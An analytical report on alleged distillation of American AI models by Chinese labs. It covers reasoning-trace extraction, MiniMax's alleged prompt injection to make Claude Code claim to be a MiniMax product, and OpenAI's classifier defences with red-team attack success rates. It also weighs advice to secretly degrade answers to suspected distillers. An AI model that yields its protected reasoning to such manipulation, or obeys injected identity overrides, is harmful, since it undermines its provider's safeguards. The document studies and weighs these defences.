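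Hiding a model's original reasoning does little to stop distillers from obtaining a reconstruction. Any model that can explain its answers can write one, and explanations are among the main things honest customers pay for. Distillers can also use a different model to write plausible steps between a question and a known answer. Anthropic says its classifiers look for prompts that draw out chains of thought for training, but a mathematics student who asks Claude to show its working sends a very similar request. As with the other signs of distillation, providers have to rely largely on volume and repetition to distinguish distillers from ordinary users.

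According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI attempted to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign. Anthropic does not distinguish the extraction from the reconstruction or give a number for either.

### Whether anyone obtained the originals

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (July 2026), Sokhansanj argued that distillation is hard to treat as theft of trade secrets because distillers mostly receive outputs that any customer could get. Sokhansanj added that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence of this.

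On 30 September, OpenAI said that a coordinated campaign had manipulated its models so that protected reasoning could appear in a form the requester could read. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or entered its databases. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, the date OpenAI gave for fully disrupting the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

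The 16,000 prompts were attempts, as 日本時事新聞 points out, and OpenAI has not published how many succeeded. If half had worked and each success had yielded 10,000 tokens, the operators would have collected 80 million tokens in the two busiest days. That is 0.4% of the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, but a developer could still use them to improve a few chosen skills.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was connected. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, before the busiest days, so K3 could have benefited at most from the small amount of activity in the first half of the month. A later Moonshot model could have used the rest.

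People seem to have extracted Claude's hidden reasoning as well. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 12 October Anthropic announced new defences, including a two-stage classifier, that had cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its own platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of its former level. The reduction implies that people had been extracting some before, although the report doesn't identify them. OpenAI also told CyberScoop that other companies' models had the same weakness it had found in its own.

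Some chains of thought on the agencies' lists were never secret. The agencies list Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Anthropic displayed that model's reasoning in full when it released the model in February 2025. They also list GPT-oss-20b for Moonshot, and anyone who runs that model can read all of its reasoning. A distiller could save the full reasoning of either model without having to extract it. "Chain-of-thought extraction" can therefore mean anything from saving displayed text to defeating a safeguard.

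There is fairly strong public evidence that outsiders obtained some of OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but weaker evidence that Moonshot was responsible. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic describes only reconstructed reasoning. Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining its hidden reasoning around the time R1 was released, but OpenAI gave no public proof.

### MiniMax and Claude Code

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product. A tool such as Claude Code sends the model standing instructions along with the user's request, including what the tool is and who made it. MiniMax allegedly tried to override that part of the instructions. The agencies do not say whether the attempt worked.

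Many companies build products on Claude and instruct it to answer under the product's name, which Anthropic allows, so giving Claude another name is not suspicious in itself. The agencies mention the injection right after saying that MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software, so MiniMax may only have wanted an internal programming tool under its own brand. The injection would still be a strange way to do that, since a paying API customer can set a name openly.

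Besides keeping Claude's name out of training data, the injection could have helped MiniMax get past refusals, because a model that treats the user as its developer may reveal instructions or reasoning it would otherwise withhold. Stan lists the injection next to MiniMax's alleged extraction of chain-of-thought data, but neither Stan nor SecureWorld reports a link between them. The allegation is some evidence that MiniMax was willing to deceive Anthropic's product, but it doesn't show how much MiniMax gained.

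### What reasoning traces are worth to a student

DeepSeek itself published one of the best-known demonstrations that long chains of thought make good training material. *DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 paper on its reasoning model, compares two ways of improving Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. One version learned to reason by trial and error through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other was trained only by supervised fine-tuning on R1's written outputs, including its reasoning. On AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics contest for American school students, the first version scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they scored 40.2% and 57.2%.

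DeepSeek concluded that the reasoning patterns found by larger models are crucial for improving smaller ones. The experiment supports this for a 32-billion-parameter student, but it doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning, because DeepSeek didn't train a version on R1's answers alone. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model and had access to every token of the original output.

OpenAI ran a more direct test, which it described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The teacher, an "Astra-class" model from the same range as OpenAI's most capable public models, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students began as copies of the same model. One trained on the summaries that ordinary users see, and the other on the exact traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests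 at the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
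| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

The student trained on exact traces outperformed the one trained on summaries in all four comparisons. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro, where the student trained on summaries did very poorly at first but ended up at 80% of the other student's score. It widened the gap on ExploitBench, where the student trained on summaries reached 73%. It is therefore unclear whether a distiller who has only summaries can make up the difference with more training.

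The result was different when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the one trained on exact traces scored only 13.6%. The second student had probably picked up the teacher's long-winded reasoning and ran out of tokens before it finished. If so, exact traces are most valuable to a developer who can also afford to let the student reason at length, and they could make a cheap, fast model worse.

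The teacher in the experiment had done only permitted, defensive work, yet the students became better at exploiting software. OpenAI concludes that a distiller could use a large collection of harmless-looking traces to acquire skills that go beyond the tasks in them. It argues that protecting traces limits this transfer. Its figures support that claim, but they also show that a good deal of skill still transfers through the summaries that any customer can read. The experiment involved one starting model and one field, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. It says it will continue the tests with other students and training methods.

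Providers could also rewrite their models' reasoning traces to make them less useful for training other models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to do this.

### How well models now resist extraction

OpenAI has built several defences against extraction. It trains its models on attacks that worked in the past, so that they refuse attempts to draw out hidden reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what users send. Another checks what the model returns and what it passes to outside tools, since reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer. OpenAI has also tied each piece of protected reasoning to the conversation it came from, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

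To measure the effect, OpenAI had six AI models attack its own. The attackers saw only what an outside user sees and changed their approach based on the replies. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts per success, GPT-6 Astra | Attempts per success, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
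| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2 | 500 |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4 | About 110 |

The 54.0% figure is for GPT-6 Astra with the defences it had at its September release. OpenAI has since added some of the improvements to that model. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is both newer and better protected, so the table can't show how much of the progress came from the model's training and how much from the surrounding safeguards.

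The second row is at least as relevant to distillation as the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% that attracted the headlines, because a distiller chooses the questions and can just as well take the reasoning from the current one. OpenAI saw 16,000 attempts on the two busiest days in July. At each model's average success rate, that many attempts would yield about 3,660 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 144 from GPT-6.2 Astra. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a distiller would make about 110 failed attacks for every trace, and each failure would give the provider another chance to notice the account.

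An average success rate can understate how often real attackers succeed, however. If a hundred methods fail and one works every time, a test that weights them equally records a success rate of about 1%. A distiller who finds the working method will use only that one and succeed every time until the provider fixes the flaw. The July campaign relied on a single flaw in this way. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they change their defences, which should prevent old flaws from coming back but can't reveal new ones.

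OpenAI also changed its rules on 20 November. 日本時事新聞 reports that they now explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. They also forbid using OpenAI's models to write training data, set tasks, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace them. The ban covers people who do this for someone else, so it seems to cover a reseller who collects traces for a laboratory. Services that connect third parties directly to OpenAI's models need prior approval, though presumably only honest aggregators will apply for it, not transfer stations.

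### What paying customers lose

These defences have drawbacks for honest customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. O’Shei concedes that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but thinks it often provides the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong. An operator who can read it may stop an agent before it deletes something important.

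At $25 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer costs about 26 cents in output, and 25 of those cents pay for text the customer never sees. The customer also can't check the token count. This is a minor worry with OpenAI or Anthropic but a larger one with gray-market resellers, several of which have greatly overstated input token counts.

Developers have to change their software too. If a program shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI now discards the reasoning that followed. The model has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes produces a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the history, or compress it with OpenAI's own tool. Anthropic has acknowledged similar drawbacks. It asked some developers to redesign their programs, and it charges for requests it blocks. It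 says it wrongly blocks under 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 10,000 in every 10 million. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no such figure in its November account.

Providers reply that users still get a summary, and that full traces would help others build models with the same dangerous skills and none of the safeguards. When OpenAI introduced o1, it also argued that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model writes it freely. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the chain of thought to be polite or presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It said it would try to make up for this by teaching the model to include useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

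The oversight argument is a good reason not to polish the reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide it, since a provider could show the raw text with a warning, as Anthropic once did. Monitoring by OpenAI also can't fully replace monitoring by the customer. OpenAI may notice an agent trying to break into a computer, but it can't know that a particular company wanted to keep the folder the agent is about to delete. If the customer sees only a summary, it might not mention the deletion.

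Full traces would still be an imperfect check, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports an experiment with multiple-choice questions in which the prompt included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. When the hint changed R1's answer, R1's written reasoning acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

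Customers can protect themselves in part by checking an agent's actions instead of its reasoning. Its commands and file changes remain visible, and a company can require a person to approve the risky ones. This catches a bad action only at the last moment, whereas someone reading the reasoning trace might have noticed the misunderstanding much earlier. Providers could offer full traces to a few vetted companies, but a single leaked or resold account would then give distillers access to them. Customers who insist on reading every step can use a model that shows its full reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1.

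## Testing for altered answers, and the advice to alter them in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI list "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" among the Chinese companies' advanced tactics. CyberInsider describes these as quality-control pipelines that detect when a provider has degraded or altered its responses. Such changes can leave a distiller with poor training data even if it gets past every access control. In the same advisory, the agencies urge American providers to degrade or alter responses without telling the customer.

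### Why distillers test what they buy

A quality check generally compares the answers a distiller is receiving with a standard, such as known correct answers or the quality of earlier ones. Anyone who buys training data in bulk needs such checks, even if no provider is taking countermeasures. If bad examples get into the training set, the developer may discover only after paying for a training run that the student model has become worse at contracts or code, and must then work out which of several hundred thousand examples caused the decline.

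The gray market is another reason to test. Zhang et al. and Wu et al. found that some resellers deliver a cheap model under an expensive model's name. A laboratory that buys Claude's answers through a transfer station and sees them get worse may not know whether the reseller or Anthropic is responsible, but it will want to stop using the answers either way.

Quality checks alone are weak evidence of distillation, because honest companies run them too. A firm that builds a customer-service product on GPT, for example, usually keeps a set of test questions and runs them whenever OpenAI updates the model.

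Random variation limits what a check can detect. Suppose a teacher normally gets 80% of 400 test questions right. Chance alone would typically move that score by about 2 points either way (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02), so a fall to 78% could easily be luck, but a fall to 60% could not. A provider that wants its changes to go unnoticed would have to keep them small, and small changes do the student little harm.

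### The recommended changes

*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) calls altering answers in secret the most operationally striking of the agencies' recommendations, because it is neither a block nor a ban. SecureWorld lists three kinds of change: shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. CyberInsider adds a fourth, sending the requests to a less capable model.

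The four changes would do very different amounts of damage.

| Change | What a distiller probably loses | What a wrongly flagged customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | Details of the method, and solutions to problems that need long working | Accuracy on hard problems |
| Weaker model | The skills that only the stronger model has | The same skills, at full price |
| Other correct reasoning | Little, perhaps nothing | Little |
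| Different style | Almost nothing | A consistent tone and format |

Substituting different but correct reasoning could even help the distiller. Developers often collect several correct solutions to one problem because a student model that has seen two methods may handle a new problem better. The substitution would hurt the distiller mainly if the new method were clumsier, such as repeated multiplication instead of the four-digit cycle in the 7¹⁰⁰ problem.

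A weaker model is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the strong model solves 80 of every 100 programming tasks and the weak one solves 60, and the distiller runs each program and keeps those that work. To get 80 working programs from the weak model, the distiller has to pay for 133 tasks instead of 100. At the earlier estimate of $1.25 a task, it can easily afford the extra third. It loses more by missing the tasks that only the strong model could solve, because the student had the most to learn from them. Weak answers are also more likely to end up in the training set for legal or creative writing, where no program can test the result.

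The provider can make any of the four changes without writing deliberate falsehoods, which would be a form of data poisoning. But in this example the weak model gets 40 tasks in 100 wrong instead of 20, so a customer who receives its answers gets twice as many errors.

The agencies are also unclear about whose answers to alter. The executive summary refers to "suspected" distillation attempts, but CyberInsider and Hsiao report that the advice covers high-confidence cases. The difference matters because many suspected accounts may be innocent. In the earlier calculations, only 23% of the accounts flagged by two overlapping tests across all accounts were guilty, compared with 91% of those flagged by a single test within a known reseller's network.

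### Differential privacy

The agencies also recommend differential privacy, according to OffSeq's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record in a database changes the probability of any result computed from it by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether a particular person was in the database. The protection comes from random noise, and a smaller ε requires more of it. To publish a count of people, for example, a standard method adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 1/ε, or 10 people when ε is 0.1. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 15 useless.

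Differential privacy is a poor defence against distillation. OffSeq says it is meant to prevent the extraction of sensitive training data, such as a medical record that a model has memorized. A distiller wants general skills, and differential privacy is designed to preserve general patterns so that people can still learn from the data. A distiller could still use a model with an excellent privacy guarantee to train a student model to debug software. Enough noise to hide that skill from a distiller would also hide it from paying customers. Independent random noise also tends to cancel out over many answers. The average of 100 noisy grades has a tenth of the noise of a single grade.

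### Experiments with answers that teach badly

Researchers have tried to write answers that are useful to read but bad to train on. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Kolter and colleagues introduced in 2025. It makes the teacher's choice of each token depend both on the token's usual probability and on how much harm the token would do to a student that trained on it:

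new weight = p(token) × e^(λ × h(token))

Here p is the teacher's usual probability for the token, h is the estimated harm, and λ is a strength that the provider chooses. At λ = 0 the probabilities don't change. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them back into probabilities.

The provider can't inspect the distiller's student, so it estimates h with a small stand-in model. It copies the stand-in and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, say, mathematics. It then compares the probabilities that the two versions give each possible next token. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, h is positive, because training on that token would push a student in the same direction.

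The earlier example about why 91 is not prime shows the effect. Suppose that after "divisible by" the teacher gives "seven" a probability of 69%, "thirteen" 30%, and "eleven", which is wrong, 1%. The values of h are invented.

| Next word | h | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | −0.5 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 15.7% |
| thirteen | 0.5 | 30.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| eleven | 2.0 | 1.0% | 7.5% | 33.8% |

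At λ = 1, the teacher mostly replaces one correct answer with another, which doesn't harm the reader, but its error rate rises from 1% to 7.5%. At λ = 2, it is wrong a third of the time.

In a talk called *Antidistillation Sampling*, Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, said the method cut the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the teacher still solved 80% of the problems. Most of the teacher's reasoning still looked sensible, but odd fragments appeared in it, such as codes for XML-RPC, a format for messages between computers, in a problem about middle-school students and money. Kolter had no doubt that a distiller could get around the method by filtering the text. Honest customers would also notice the fragments.

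It is unclear how much of this effect would carry over to a real campaign. A laboratory that spreads its requests over several providers would receive altered text only on accounts a provider had identified, and would mix that text with good data from elsewhere. Its student model might also have hundreds of times as many parameters as the models researchers can afford to use in such experiments.

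Ma and colleagues consider the earlier methods impractical because they make the teacher significantly worse along with the student. In theirs, the teacher reasons normally and software rewrites the reasoning before the customer sees it, keeping the final answer correct. They report that instructing a language model to do the rewriting weakened students considerably without reducing the teacher's accuracy. This is better for honest customers than the earlier methods, but it adds little protection for models that show only a summary of their reasoning.

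Rewriting answers can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student model picks up in training and later reproduces. A watermark doesn't reduce what the distiller gains, but it could provide evidence in a dispute such as the one over Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it would do almost no harm to a customer the provider had wrongly suspected. For a provider that isn't sure of its suspects, watermarking seems more sensible than making the answers worse.

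Paraphrasing a model's answers does very little to prevent distillation. OwnYourAI's summary of an evaluation of several defences gives scores for how well distillation still works after paraphrasing. A score of 1 appears to mean that the student model learned as much from the paraphrased answers as from the originals.

| Rewording | Effectiveness of distillation | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
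| Light | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Substantial | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Complete | 1.012 | 0.070 |

The complete rewrite cost the most and left the student slightly better off. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the steps, and the student learns mainly from the steps. This result counts heavily against stylistic variation, one of the changes the agencies recommend. Kolter's and Ma's results show that some other changes can hurt a student much more than a reader, at least when the distiller takes no precautions, so OwnYourAI goes too far in concluding that any output useful to legitimate users remains useful for distillation.

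### What providers have disclosed

No American provider appears to have announced that it secretly gives suspected distillers worse answers. Anthropic came closest in February 2026, when it said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not explain how the safeguards would work.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards, such as hiding the full chain of thought, also make the output less useful for training a student model. But they apply to every customer, and developers can read about them and adjust their software.

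The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no provider alters answers in secret, since a provider that took the agencies' advice would have no reason to announce it. The distillers' quality checks don't show whether providers alter answers either. Distillers may have built them because providers had begun altering answers, because they expected providers to start, or because resellers were cheating them.

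### Customers flagged by mistake

Customers know immediately when Anthropic suspends their account, and they can appeal. If they get weaker answers instead, they will probably blame the prompt, bad luck or a disappointing new version of Claude. Suppose a small software company runs several coding agents overnight and a provider mistakes it for a distiller. The agents start failing to fix the kinds of bugs they used to fix, and the company's programmers spend a week looking for a fault in their own code.

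Secrecy also prevents the provider from finding out that it was wrong. If it suspended the roughly 3,000 innocent accounts flagged in the overlapping-tests example, angry customers would soon complain, and their complaints would show which signs were misleading. If it altered their answers instead, few would complain, and the provider might take their silence as proof that its detector worked. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the advice, because it allows mistakes to continue indefinitely.

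The provider also charges the customer for one model and delivers another, as Zhang and colleagues found gray-market resellers doing. A provider could reserve the right to do this in its terms of service. Without such a clause, it could struggle to defend itself if a customer sued, and a non-binding advisory would not obviously excuse it. Customers are also less able to detect the substitution now that providers hide the full reasoning.

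When a provider alters answers on a reseller's accounts, most of them may go to people who have nothing to do with distillation. In the earlier example of a laboratory that sends 10% of a transfer station's traffic, other customers would receive nine out of ten altered answers. The provider owes these customers less than it owes an honest subscriber, because they bought access it forbids. But some of them are academics, and readers of their papers could not know that the published results described a deliberately weakened model.

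### The exception for researchers and evaluators

The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators. SecureWorld reports that providers should tell these groups about changes instead of silently degrading their answers.

For example, suppose a new model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while the weaker model that the provider serves to suspected distillers completes 20%. An evaluator who unknowingly received the weaker model would report half the true success rate, and a government might allow a release that it would otherwise have questioned. If the weaker model is easier to talk into harmful answers, the evaluator could also overstate how readily the new model gives them.

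Evaluators are especially likely to look like distillers. They use software to send thousands of similar prompts on one subject, and often want to see the model's reasoning. Many also use a model as an autograder, which scores another model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillers exploit autograders by asking for the complete evaluation method, including its quality criteria and how the model spots errors. A researcher checking whether an autograder is reliable has to ask much the same questions.

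A provider could keep a list of approved researchers and never alter the answers their accounts receive. This would work for a government institute that already has an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, but not for an evaluator who buys access anonymously to check that ordinary customers get the same model as the institutes do. A list would also attract impostors, as Anthropic's access route for security researchers already has. Providers could instead attach to each answer a verifiable label naming the model that produced it. This would protect anonymous evaluators, but distillers could read the label too.

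The exception also leaves out many researchers who train models. Toner told the Senate that people largely regard researchers' distillation as legitimate as long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes training on the outputs of closed models as an industry standard that has always been a grey area. Lambert worked on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, which distilled them from a mix of open and closed models. A university group doing the same on a smaller scale isn't evaluating Claude and may not be studying safety, so a provider could follow the agencies' advice fully and still spoil the group's data.

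### Secret alteration or open suspension

According to SecureWorld, the agencies argue for secrecy because a distiller who learns of the switch to a degraded model can route around it. Suspending the account has the same drawback, as the earlier discussion of failover showed. If the provider instead leaves the account open and secretly alters the answers, the distiller may keep paying for bad data while the provider continues to monitor the account.

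How much a provider gains by altering answers in secret depends on how long the change goes unnoticed. Suppose a campaign collects 1,000,000 exchanges at an even rate over 30 days, and the provider identifies all the campaign's accounts at the end of day 10.

| Response | Good exchanges before the response | Poor exchanges collected afterwards | Main cost to the distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 333,000 | None | A few hours, if replacement accounts are ready |
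| Alteration, noticed after five days | 333,000 | 167,000 | Five days and about $10,400 |
| Alteration, never noticed | 333,000 | 667,000 | A training set that is two-thirds poor data |

The dollar figure is based on the earlier coding example, in which 20 exchanges cost $1.25, and is trivial for a company that trains large models. Losing five days is more of a nuisance, particularly if the distiller can't tell when the answers changed and has to recheck everything it collected. Only the last case does serious damage, and the distillers' quality checks are meant to prevent it. The provider could vary its changes to make them harder to spot, but they would still have to be large enough to affect the student.

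OpenAI suspends accounts openly. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on what OpenAI said in November, says that the company bans networks of coordinated accounts, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands in a week, and that the rate rose markedly in the summer. According to 新智元, OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. Closing a network all at once makes it harder for distillers to switch to other accounts than closing them one by one. It can also close an innocent account that shares a payment card or network address with a distiller's, but the owner at least learns of the ban.

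Publishing the advice also made secret alterations less of a surprise. Distillers probably learned little from it, since the agencies report that distillers were already testing for altered answers. It may even hinder them by giving them more reason to doubt each batch of data and spend more on checks, whether or not any provider has altered an answer. Honest customers had less reason to be suspicious before the advisory, but SecureWorld points out that legitimate heavy users might now reasonably wonder whether a provider is silently downgrading them too.

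A provider could reduce the harm without warning individual suspects. It could state in its terms that it may serve a weaker model to accounts under strong suspicion, limit the change to a week or two, and have an employee review the evidence before closing or restoring the account. An innocent company would lose at most two weeks of good answers, and could ask for its money back if the provider told it afterwards. An anonymous evaluator would still need to be told about the weaker model before publishing any results.

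## How strong the agencies' evidence is

Much of what the NSA, CISA and FBI allege was already public when they issued the advisory. Most of the new claims came without evidence that an outsider could check.

### Where the claims come from

Several passages in the advisory closely follow Anthropic's February 2026 post. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used prompts asking for reconstructed reasoning, and Stan's account of the advisory describes the same technique in very similar words. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and the agencies may have worked from Anthropic's post or from the records behind it.

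| Claim in the advisory | Earliest known public version | Does the advisory confirm it independently? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had models narrate the reasoning behind finished answers | Anthropic, February 2026 | Probably not |
| Moonshot AI wanted agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision | Anthropic, February 2026 | Probably not |
| MiniMax moved traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Anthropic, February 2026 | Probably not |
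| Proxy networks run tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts | Anthropic, February 2026 | No, the agencies cite industry disclosures |
| Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on output from Claude Fable 5 | Michael Kratsios of the White House, July 2026 | Unclear |
| Lists of GPT, Gemini and Grok models for each company | None in this detail | New |
| StepFun pooled its employees' accounts | None | New |
| Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | None | New |
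| MiniMax tried prompt injection on Claude Code | None | New |

The older claims may still be right despite the overlap, since Anthropic has the records of Claude's use and is better placed than anyone to notice a campaign against it. But someone who reads both documents has only one source for these claims. The agencies may also have seen records that Anthropic never published. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the president told government agencies in a 5 June memorandum to build partnerships with private companies against distillation. A government review of Anthropic's raw records would strengthen the evidence considerably, but the agencies don't mention one.

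Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused companies, and it used the February post to argue that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. It is unlikely to have invented campaigns by named companies, especially since it says industry partners had seen some of the same actors. It is more likely to have counted too much traffic as distillation. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) describes a further accusation Anthropic made in September 2026, that Chinese laboratories had diverted their own customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the replies as their own. If this is true, some of the traffic from these companies served their customers, whether or not the companies also kept the replies for training.

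The new claims are harder to judge. Linking the pooled accounts to StepFun's employees would require matching account details to the company's staff or getting information from inside the company. The Z.AI claim concerns models from two competing providers, so supporting it would require records from both providers, from a reseller or from Z.AI. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and could have obtained this kind of information. If it did, it has a good reason not to publish the evidence, which could reveal how it was collected. Readers still have to trust the agencies on these claims, and the impossible dates in the DeepSeek list show that the agencies didn't check every detail.

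The attribution section lists models and skills but gives no account identifiers, network addresses, sample prompts or comparisons between the teacher's outputs and the student's. Its one footnote cites DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The same agencies' hacking advisory a month later came with a file of technical traces that defenders could search for in their systems. Press accounts of the distillation advisory don't mention anything similar.

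*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead. The September advisory repeats the accusation, but its attribution section offers nothing that would answer their criticism.

### What the Chinese government knew

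The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not claim that Beijing ordered, paid for or helped with the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and offer the government's awareness as an inference. CyberScoop goes further than the agencies, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by political leaders in Beijing.

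Under the analytic standards of American intelligence agencies, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. If the three agencies used the word in that sense, they put the chance that the government did not know at 20 to 45%.

The date when the Chinese government is supposed to have known also matters. Anthropic's accusations were in the news from February 2026, and China's Ministry of State Security warned about transfer stations in June. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Beijing was therefore aware of the allegations by September. The agencies' claim adds information only if it covers 2024 and 2025, before the public accusations. The attribution section does not explain how the agencies know what officials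 knew then.

Published Chinese documents give some indirect support to the agencies' claims. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese research on distilling the reasoning of frontier models, and some on making distillation harder to detect. Much of this work came from researchers affiliated with the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. But the government documents don't instruct companies to distill American models. A factory could follow the policy by distilling a Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, into a smaller one that runs on its own machines. Officials who promote distillation may also not know that a particular company uses false accounts.

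Anthropic's September accusation, if true, is some evidence against close state control. Free Press Journal reports that the diverted prompts exposed sensitive military and government data to Claude, and a government supervising the operation is unlikely to have wanted its own secrets sent to an American company.

### Whether distillation is the "core"

The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of the companies' model development. Scale and sophistication show that the companies wanted the data and put effort into getting it, but not how much the data improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models, and none has published such a test.

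There is still a reasonable case for the agencies' view. The later stages of training need relatively little data, and DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B showed that a model can gain more from learning a strong model's reasoning than from practising on its own. A company can also use an American model at many points in its work. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* lists writing training examples, cleaning and scoring existing data, and ranking pairs of answers for reinforcement learning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

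Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Suppose an American model scores 80 on a test, and a Chinese company's model scores 72 with distillation but would score 60 without it. Distillation has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so it is the main reason the gap narrowed, and the official is right about that. But the company would have scored 60 of its 72 points anyway, so "core" would be a poor description of how it develops its models.

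The companies' technical reports give the second view some support. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes ways of using less memory, activating only part of the model for each token, and calculating at lower precision. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes a new algorithm for adjusting the weights during training and a system that generates practice tasks with simulated software tools. Other laboratories can test such methods, and the outputs of American models don't explain them.

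The reports are less convincing about where the companies' training examples came from, because a company that used fraudulent accounts would have reason to leave them out of a technical report. DeepSeek writes that an internal version of R1 produced V3's reasoning examples. It says its older V2.5 model wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them. But the agencies list creative writing and question answering among the skills they say DeepSeek took from American models. Either the agencies mean later versions of V3, or one of the two accounts is wrong or incomplete.

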